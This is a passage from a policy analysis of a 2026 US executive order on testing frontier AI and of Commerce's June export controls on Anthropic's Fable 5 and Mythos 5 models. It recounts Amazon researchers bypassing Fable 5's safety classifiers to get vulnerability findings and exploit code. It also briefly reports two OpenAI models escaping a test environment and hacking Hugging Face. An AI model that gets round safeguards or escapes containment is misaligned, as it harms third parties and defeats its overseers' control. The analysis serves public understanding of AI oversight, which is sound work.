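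Ji's description fits the text of the order less well than it fits the events of June, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But the export controls that preceded that request did not come from the order, and the government could have imposed them without it.

The order also gives companies little protection. Like most executive orders, it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer would need some other legal basis for a complaint if officials kept its model for longer than 30 days or leaked its details. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, untrustworthy insiders, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework.

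CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, since most of the major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. That is a fair point about access, but the order also adds a common threshold, a role for the NSA and government input in choosing the first outside users, none of which were in what NIST announced about the agreements.

### What leaked from the framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official confirmed that the framework had been complete by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review the text. Yicai reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle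 details, so the document may have been less final than the official implied.

Officials did not let the companies keep, scan or photograph the document, so the companies have since had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9. Everything outsiders know about the framework's contents therefore comes from unnamed people describing a text they saw briefly.

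The most detailed account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one that users can reach only through the developer's service) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those terms. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once they are public.

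This definition differs from the one in the order, which depends on hacking ability alone and does not mention whether a model is open. "National security risks" could also cover help with biological or chemical weapons. Or the phrase may loosely describe the classified threshold, which officials could not have disclosed to people without security clearances. One of Axios' sources said in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

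During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. The account does not specify whether the limits would apply to government employees, the developer's own staff or both. If they apply to the developer's staff, the review could slow the company's work on the model, which would weaken Sacks's argument that 30 days has no downside.

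Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. At the meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Testing such versions would avoid the kind of faults that affected the early tests of OpenAI's o1, but it is hard to reconcile with a window that closes before the trusted partners get the model.

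A month later, companies still did not know how they were supposed to approach the government, who would examine their models, or exactly which models were covered. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, which matters to Britain because its testers often get models before release.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials had told companies in August to expect a public event that month, but the framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had asked for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. By early December, no official text had become public, and no company was publicly known to have signed the framework.

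Companies signed a different document on September 29, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which concerns internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The deadlines for hiring auditors that Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* are also part of that commitment. It is not publicly known whether the NSA has finished its benchmark, where the threshold lies, or which models, if any, have gone through the 30-day procedure.

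### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but does not classify the framework or require its publication. Asked why the administration was withholding the framework, the White House official replied that unclassified material was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, people familiar with the discussions said the framework was also being withheld for national security reasons and because it was still evolving.

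There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. A foreign government could learn from them which kinds of attack American officials fear most. But these reasons do not apply to rules about whom a developer should contact, how long officials take to answer or how they protect a company's secrets. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

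The argument that the document was still evolving is stronger, since early publication could commit officials to rules they had not yet tested. But agencies often handle this by publishing a draft and revising it, and the administration had already shown its text to more than ten companies.

#### An advantage for large companies

The three companies that commented on the draft also make the models the framework is most likely to cover. They could adapt the rules to how they work, and they know what to expect. Some in the industry told Semafor that smaller developers may stay out of the program because they know too little about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

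Consulting the leading developers first was reasonable, because a framework they rejected would have been useless. Limiting the first version to the most advanced models also made sense. But a smaller company approaching the frontier has to plan its launch months ahead, and it can't account for rules it hasn't seen.

The choice of trusted partners gives some AI users a similar advantage. A bank with early access can repair its systems before criminals get a comparable tool, while a competitor without access has to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that this gives officials a way to pick winners and losers, though they thought the cyber threat was serious enough to justify the risk.

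#### Open-weight models

Leaving out open-weight models spares their developers a delay, and it pleases companies such as Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models improve security. It also denies those developers the early testing and contact with officials that closed developers get.

The exemption for open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add filters or switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open models. But a voluntary American program would not reach Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, and would delay only their American competitors. Officials told companies at the August meeting that the program might include open models later.

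#### A threshold that nobody can contest

Christopher Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, objected that a company can decline to join the program but cannot decline to have its product labeled a covered frontier model. The NSA decides whether the label applies using a test the company cannot see, so a company that believed the NSA had made a mistake would not know what evidence to offer.

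The order attaches no legal duty to the label, and the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model unless someone gives it access. The objection therefore applies mainly to models that are already public or that the government has received under another agreement. The label could still affect a company's reputation or its sales to the government, and officials might rely on it when deciding whether to use other powers.

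Classification also causes problems inside the companies. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a collection of reactions on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. The researchers training a model might therefore not know whether the order covered it. The same critic asked what intelligence officials could do in 30 days to make a model safer. They could, for example, help potential victims repair their systems, which would leave the world better prepared for the model without changing the model.

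#### A narrow focus on hacking

The Congressional Research Service described the order as part of a shift away from AI safety, which includes making models act in line with human values, and toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. The order's threshold would miss a model that is poor at hacking but could give dangerous help with a biological weapon. CAISI's agreements partly fill this gap, since its testers have also examined biological and chemical risks, but the agreements cover only the companies that signed them.

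The framework focuses on release, but a model can also cause harm during testing, before any 30-day window opens. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Axios' sources said that the final framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

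#### Speed, and who should be in charge

The best argument for the administration's approach is its speed. Congress had passed no law on testing frontier models, and powerful new ones were arriving every few weeks. Before the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that even a modest official process would be better than back-channel government access on terms officials set case by case. They also predicted that without such a process, a White House under pressure after a serious cyberattack would overreact.

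A framework that most companies cannot read provides only some of that benefit. Participants have a process to follow, while everyone else still faces what Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called a "shadow AI policy" of individual interventions without clear rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". That goes too far, because companies can refuse to take part, but outsiders cannot check how freely they can refuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, also criticized the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

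Members of Congress also asked which part of government should evaluate frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a civilian agency that the public can question, and five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its evaluation standards. The NSA has expertise in offensive hacking that few civilian bodies can match, but its culture of secrecy makes it a poor choice for explaining decisions to the public, and the order gives no other agency that job.

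### Proposals to strengthen the order

In October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed two changes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Liu accepts that the program should stay voluntary and the benchmark classified. She mainly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right technical knowledge can catch mistakes.

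She would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers are nonprofit laboratories that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, staff with security clearances and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud computing services.

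This would answer part of Koopman's objection, because an expert outside the NSA could notice a badly designed test or a wrong result. But the developer still couldn't see the threshold or argue its own case. The laboratories would also be more independent of the companies than of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money. If the assessor's work had to fit within the 30 days, the NSA would have less time for its own tests.

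Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organization's function, so a regional power company, for example, could see whether it qualified. This would be the easier of the two changes to make, because it would reveal nothing about the benchmark and need no new law. It would also make favoritism easier to detect, since a rejected applicant could compare itself with those on the list.

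NIST's independence has become less certain since she wrote. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Published criteria would still limit what political staff could do unnoticed, but only if NIST also disclosed which organizations received access.

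## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. That Friday, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on both models, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched them off for every customer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein identified the requirement as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

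### The launch of June 9

With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to sell most of a Mythos model's capabilities while blocking its use for hacking. Fable 5's safeguards redirect certain requests, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to Project Glasswing partners, lacked some of these safeguards.

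Anthropic set Fable 5's safety classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a buffer around the dangerous ones. An attacker who got past the classifiers would then most likely reach only a harmless task. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made it much wider than for any earlier model. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. At launch, it warned that people would still find some jailbreaks, because it suspected that no developer could yet build a model that resisted all of them.

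### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

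On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those made by Anthropic's competitors. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

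Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan's source added that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a threat.

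The two sides agree that Anthropic did not promise to withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official recalled Amodei asking for more time and information, and Bessent telling him he was making a "bad decision". The same official called the export controls "a last resort" in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Trump personally authorized them.

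Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. It required a license before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic does not collect its users' nationality, as the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka pointed out, so it had no quick way to keep the models running only for Americans. Its older models stayed available.

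Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, held calls with Anthropic on Saturday, and the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

### Who reviewed the models, and who decided

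Fable 5 had not gone through the 30-day procedure in Trump's order because officials had not yet written the rules for it, but government testers had examined the model. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not name the US agency, but its testing agreement was with CAISI.

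Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the power to clear a model, so CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, overstated their role when it described Fable 5 as "reviewed and cleared" before launch. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the June 9 launch date several times and nobody had objected. By that account, officials could have raised concerns earlier, but their silence did not mean they had found the model safe.

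It is not publicly known whether CAISI tested Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter. The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls, but this may not have included CAISI, which, like BIS, is part of Commerce. CAISI did test the safeguards at some point before June 30. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the original version and a repaired one "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported this fairly, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed failure had led to the order. CAISI has not published an assessment.

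The NSA's role is better documented, though only through unnamed sources. It was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration had approved 111 organizations, many of them foreign, to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the firm, denied any link with China.

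The agency may also have seen firsthand what Mythos could do. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described Mythos breaking into classified systems within hours, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems*, which draws on The Economist.

These earlier worries help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Concern about who its partners were, or about the power of the underlying model, would be a reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. A way around Fable 5's safeguards would not be, because the partners already had a version with fewer safeguards. The NSA evidently wanted controls, but it is not publicly known whether the agency took part in the June 12 decision.

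### How the order worked in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority for controlling exports of civilian products that also have military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a public list of controlled items. No entry on the list covered Claude. A Biden administration rule would have added the weights of some models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

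Commerce therefore used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send privately and which takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

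He then defined the transactions that needed a license. They included sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text that Bloomberg obtained and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted. The second half of that phrase relies on the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. In practice the letter would have worked like this:

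| Person using Fable 5 | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Neither the user nor the destination is foreign |
| Mexican citizen with permanent US residence, in Ohio | No | Permanent residents are not "foreign persons" under the rules |
| Canadian on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office | Yes | Deemed export to Canada |
| US citizen visiting Paris | Yes, on a literal reading | Export to a foreign destination |

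Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and immigration status. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company supplied the models without a license. He wrote that the requirement applied "until further notice" and gave no reason for it.

The two provisions fit the order poorly. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order also stopped a hospital in Denmark or a bank in Japan from using the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) concedes that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but the firm knew of no precedent for using that fear to require a license for every foreign person.

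On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Liccardo's office published. Section 4817 also requires consultation among agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control, and the members asked whether Commerce had taken these steps or on what basis it could skip them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested all models against one standard, and who could decide to restore access. They requested answers by June 26.

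### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and sends back an answer. The user never receives the model's weights, source code or design. Commerce has jurisdiction over a user abroad only if this exchange counts as sending the model out of the country, and over a foreigner in the United States only if it counts as a "release" of technology or source code.

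Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the most detailed case against Commerce. BIS itself explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because the technology may remain hidden. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Companies have relied on three BIS advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown noted that all three were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

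The House also seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the regulations already covered such use. But one chamber's vote is only modest evidence of what an earlier statute means, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about an existing power.

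Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. The developer can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities this way without access to its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. On this argument, access to a frontier model differs from access to ordinary cloud software because the service can leak the technology behind it.

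The regulations' treatment of object code is awkward for that argument. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and people can read, but not object code, which computers run and people mostly cannot read. Object code is left out even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release just because they could be used for distillation. Distillation may well be the faster route at this scale, but that would be a reason to change the rule, which Commerce had not done.

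Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that the controlled items are the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a user in another country, that code would cross the border even though the weights stay hidden from the user. But Lutnick named the two models as the controlled items, not their answers, and did not identify any other controlled product that the answers would help someone build. Most of what Fable 5 writes also has nothing to do with hacking.

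The weights are the easiest to control, because giving them to a foreigner clearly transfers the technology. An order limited to weights would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but hardly any customers. It might also have shut out researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

Commerce's legal case was thus strongest for much narrower controls than the ones it imposed. To justify stopping all foreign use, it would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Lawyers at Centre Law Group found the government's case persuasive on roughly these grounds, arguing that officials who fear a leak should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good reason to act fast when the agency has jurisdiction, but it cannot create jurisdiction that the regulations do not give.

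The order also raises a free speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected expression. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" partly for that reason. Using the president's sanctions powers instead would not have avoided the problem. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

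On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion had built its platform around Fable 5 and argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to its law firm (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce can still take the position that it is.

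### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic checked whether other models could match the results in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and not to any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

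The retest is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have extracted from Fable 5, because a stronger model can do more than a weaker one once its safeguards fail. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, ran the test itself while preparing to go public.

Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She thought the model had done what defenders need AI to do. Stan reports in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026) that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called on the government to reverse the order. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a weaker Claude model to carry out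 a complete ransomware attack on a test machine. His account supports both Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was not unusual and Jassy's worry about every leading model.

Sacks, giving the government's side, wrote that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. An administration official gave Axios a different reason for keeping the model locked down, saying the government first had to harden its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another report, based on a single source, attributed the order partly to fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

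The need to harden government systems would apply to any model as powerful as Mythos, regardless of Amazon's report and however good the model's safeguards, until defenders were ready. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's retest doesn't address this concern because it compared one set of results, not the models' full abilities.

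Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, described two possible standards for restricting a model. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools. This keeps controls rare and avoids punishing American companies for abilities that anyone can get elsewhere. Under the second, a government restricts a model because it has a dangerous ability, even if rival models have it too. This lets the government act before it has proof, which matters because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Hoefer added that the second standard is much easier to administer because officials do not need to know what every other model in the world can do.

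On the public evidence, the first standard gives little support for withdrawing Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got results that a Chinese model could match, and American export controls don't restrict what people in China do with that model. Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so it would qualify for control under either standard. But Anthropic had given it to organizations using it for defense, and cutting them off left their software exposed for longer.

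Overly strict controls also do harm that appears only later. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at Commerce, argued in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that they push foreign buyers toward other suppliers, as happened with night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption. Politicians in allied countries soon made similar points about American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Reinsch was equally pessimistic about weak controls and about Anthropic's chances of patching the problem permanently.

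### Whether Anthropic launched too soon

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about releasing Fable 5 and had been "overly confident". The source said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

The public record does not show a careless launch. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff, invited two governments to attack the product and told officials the launch date in advance. A partner found a narrow jailbreak within days, as the company had predicted. Criticism of Anthropic's response on June 12 is more plausible. It could have suspended Fable 5 for a weekend while it examined Amazon's report with the government, which would have hurt it far less than losing 18 days. But if its account is right, officials gave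 it 90 minutes to withdraw a major product over a threat they would not describe.

### Claims of political motive

The administration and Anthropic were already in a bitter dispute. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions covering autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the two sides failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would favor it.

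Several critics saw the export order as part of this feud. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a significant escalation in the "politicization of AI", though he thought Anthropic had invited controls by campaigning for them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block dangerous models, with protections against political favoritism. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found the order "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting allies off from Claude.

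Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the critics some support by celebrating the order and writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks was friendlier that weekend, writing that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and expected an easy solution.

Hegseth's remark shows hostility, but there is no public evidence that he took part in the decision. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the NSA's reported objections concerned Mythos and its foreign users. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, also limited a launch at the government's request. The feud may have had more effect on how officials and Amodei dealt with each other on June 12, when they had a few hours to settle a technical disagreement and little reason for trust.

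## How the export order was lifted and how it could return

Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps, with letters on June 26 and June 30, 2026. He addressed both to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, rather than to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials during the talks, while Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the controls once it had dealt with their security concerns.

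### The two letters

On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had brought "significant progress". Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would end up serving a hostile country's military intelligence. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, but he did not explain what Anthropic had changed. Since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the main protection was probably the restriction of access to those partners.

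An annex to the letter listed those users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that they were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Earlier in June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos. Foreign organizations apparently remained without access, including UK AISI, which was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to Stanciuc.

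Under the letter, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained under export control. Read literally, this meant a Canadian engineer in San Francisco could work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the more protected model. Lutnick wrote that the other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

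Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had trained a safety classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Fox Business said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

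Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required", which implies that the law had required one before. Commerce lifted the controls but kept its claim that access to a model can be an export. Lutnick also posted on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests preclearance, but the administration's executive order on AI, signed four weeks earlier, did not authorize mandatory preclearance.

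| | June 26 letter | June 30 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Who no longer needed a license | Listed organizations, their foreign employees, Anthropic's foreign employees | Everyone the June 12 controls had covered |
| Stated reason | Progress in the talks and appropriate safeguards for certain partners | BIS's evaluation of the current diversion risks |
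| Models covered by Anthropic's promise to cooperate | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Mythos, Fable and future models |
| What Commerce may do | Adjust the scope of the controls; change the list of users "at any time" | Reconsider its decisions and whether to reimpose a license requirement |
| Grounds | Changed circumstances | Changed circumstances, or Anthropic's failure to keep its commitments |

### Two separate grounds for reimposing the controls

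On June 26 Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, according to Axios. Most of the controls were still in force, so this left him room to tighten or loosen them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) quotes the corresponding passage of June 30, under which Commerce may reconsider its decisions, and whether to require licenses again, "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic therefore regained both models but accepted that it could also lose them by failing to keep its commitments.

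The word "or" means that either ground is enough. If a researcher published a new jailbreak for Fable 5 in February 2027, Commerce could treat it as a change of circumstances and require licenses again, even if Anthropic told the government the same day and repaired the fault within a week, as it promised. If Anthropic caught criminals misusing the model and banned them, but took three months to tell officials, Commerce could cite a broken commitment even though the danger might have passed.

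Circumstances can also change through events outside Anthropic's control, such as a war or a discovery about how foreign spies are using American models. The two grounds interact awkwardly because Anthropic promised to report malicious activity. Its reports could become evidence that circumstances have changed, but withholding them would break a commitment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have sent Anthropic another "is informed" letter without Lutnick's clause, because its power to send them comes from export regulations. The clause does not expand that power. Section 744.22(b), in the text published by BIS, still requires an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, and a late report to the government is not such a risk in itself. Commerce would have to explain how the late report made diversion more likely, or rely on its separate authority over emerging technologies.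 The clause is mainly a warning that Anthropic could face legal consequences for breaking promises that no statute required it to make.

### What a new order would take

According to S&P Global, "is informed" letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, so a few people could make the decision quickly. On June 26 Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider in his own name ("I reserve"), but on June 30 he reserved it for Commerce, so the right as worded does not depend on his staying in office.

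At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler was asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis before the June 12 order. He said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department, and named CAISI. A future order might therefore rest on CAISI's findings. That complicates CAISI's voluntary testing, because a developer that gives it generous access may be helping to provide evidence for controls on its own product.

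Section 744.22 does not require BIS to warn a company, show it evidence or hold a hearing before sending a letter, and the license requirement takes effect immediately. Applying for a license would probably not have helped much, because BIS reviews applications under this section with a "presumption of denial".

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires public notice and comment before a new rule, sets standards for formal hearings, and lets people challenge arbitrary decisions in court. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from these requirements, with two exceptions. This exemption allowed Lutnick to impose a worldwide restriction by private letter.

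The June 30 letter guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane objected, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's general rules do provide an appeal. Under the bureau's *Part 756*, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of its administrative actions has 45 days to ask the under secretary for industry and security to reconsider. The listed exceptions do not mention "is informed" letters, so Anthropic could probably have appealed, and perhaps its customers could have too.

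An appeal would be a weak protection. The under secretary may refuse a hearing, need only decide within "a reasonable time", and makes the department's final decision. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. To grant an appeal, Kessler, the under secretary, would have to overrule Lutnick, his superior. An appeal would at least produce written reasons, which the June 12 letter lacked. Anthropic had until July 27 to file one, but negotiation had ended the controls nearly four weeks before that deadline.

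### What a court could do

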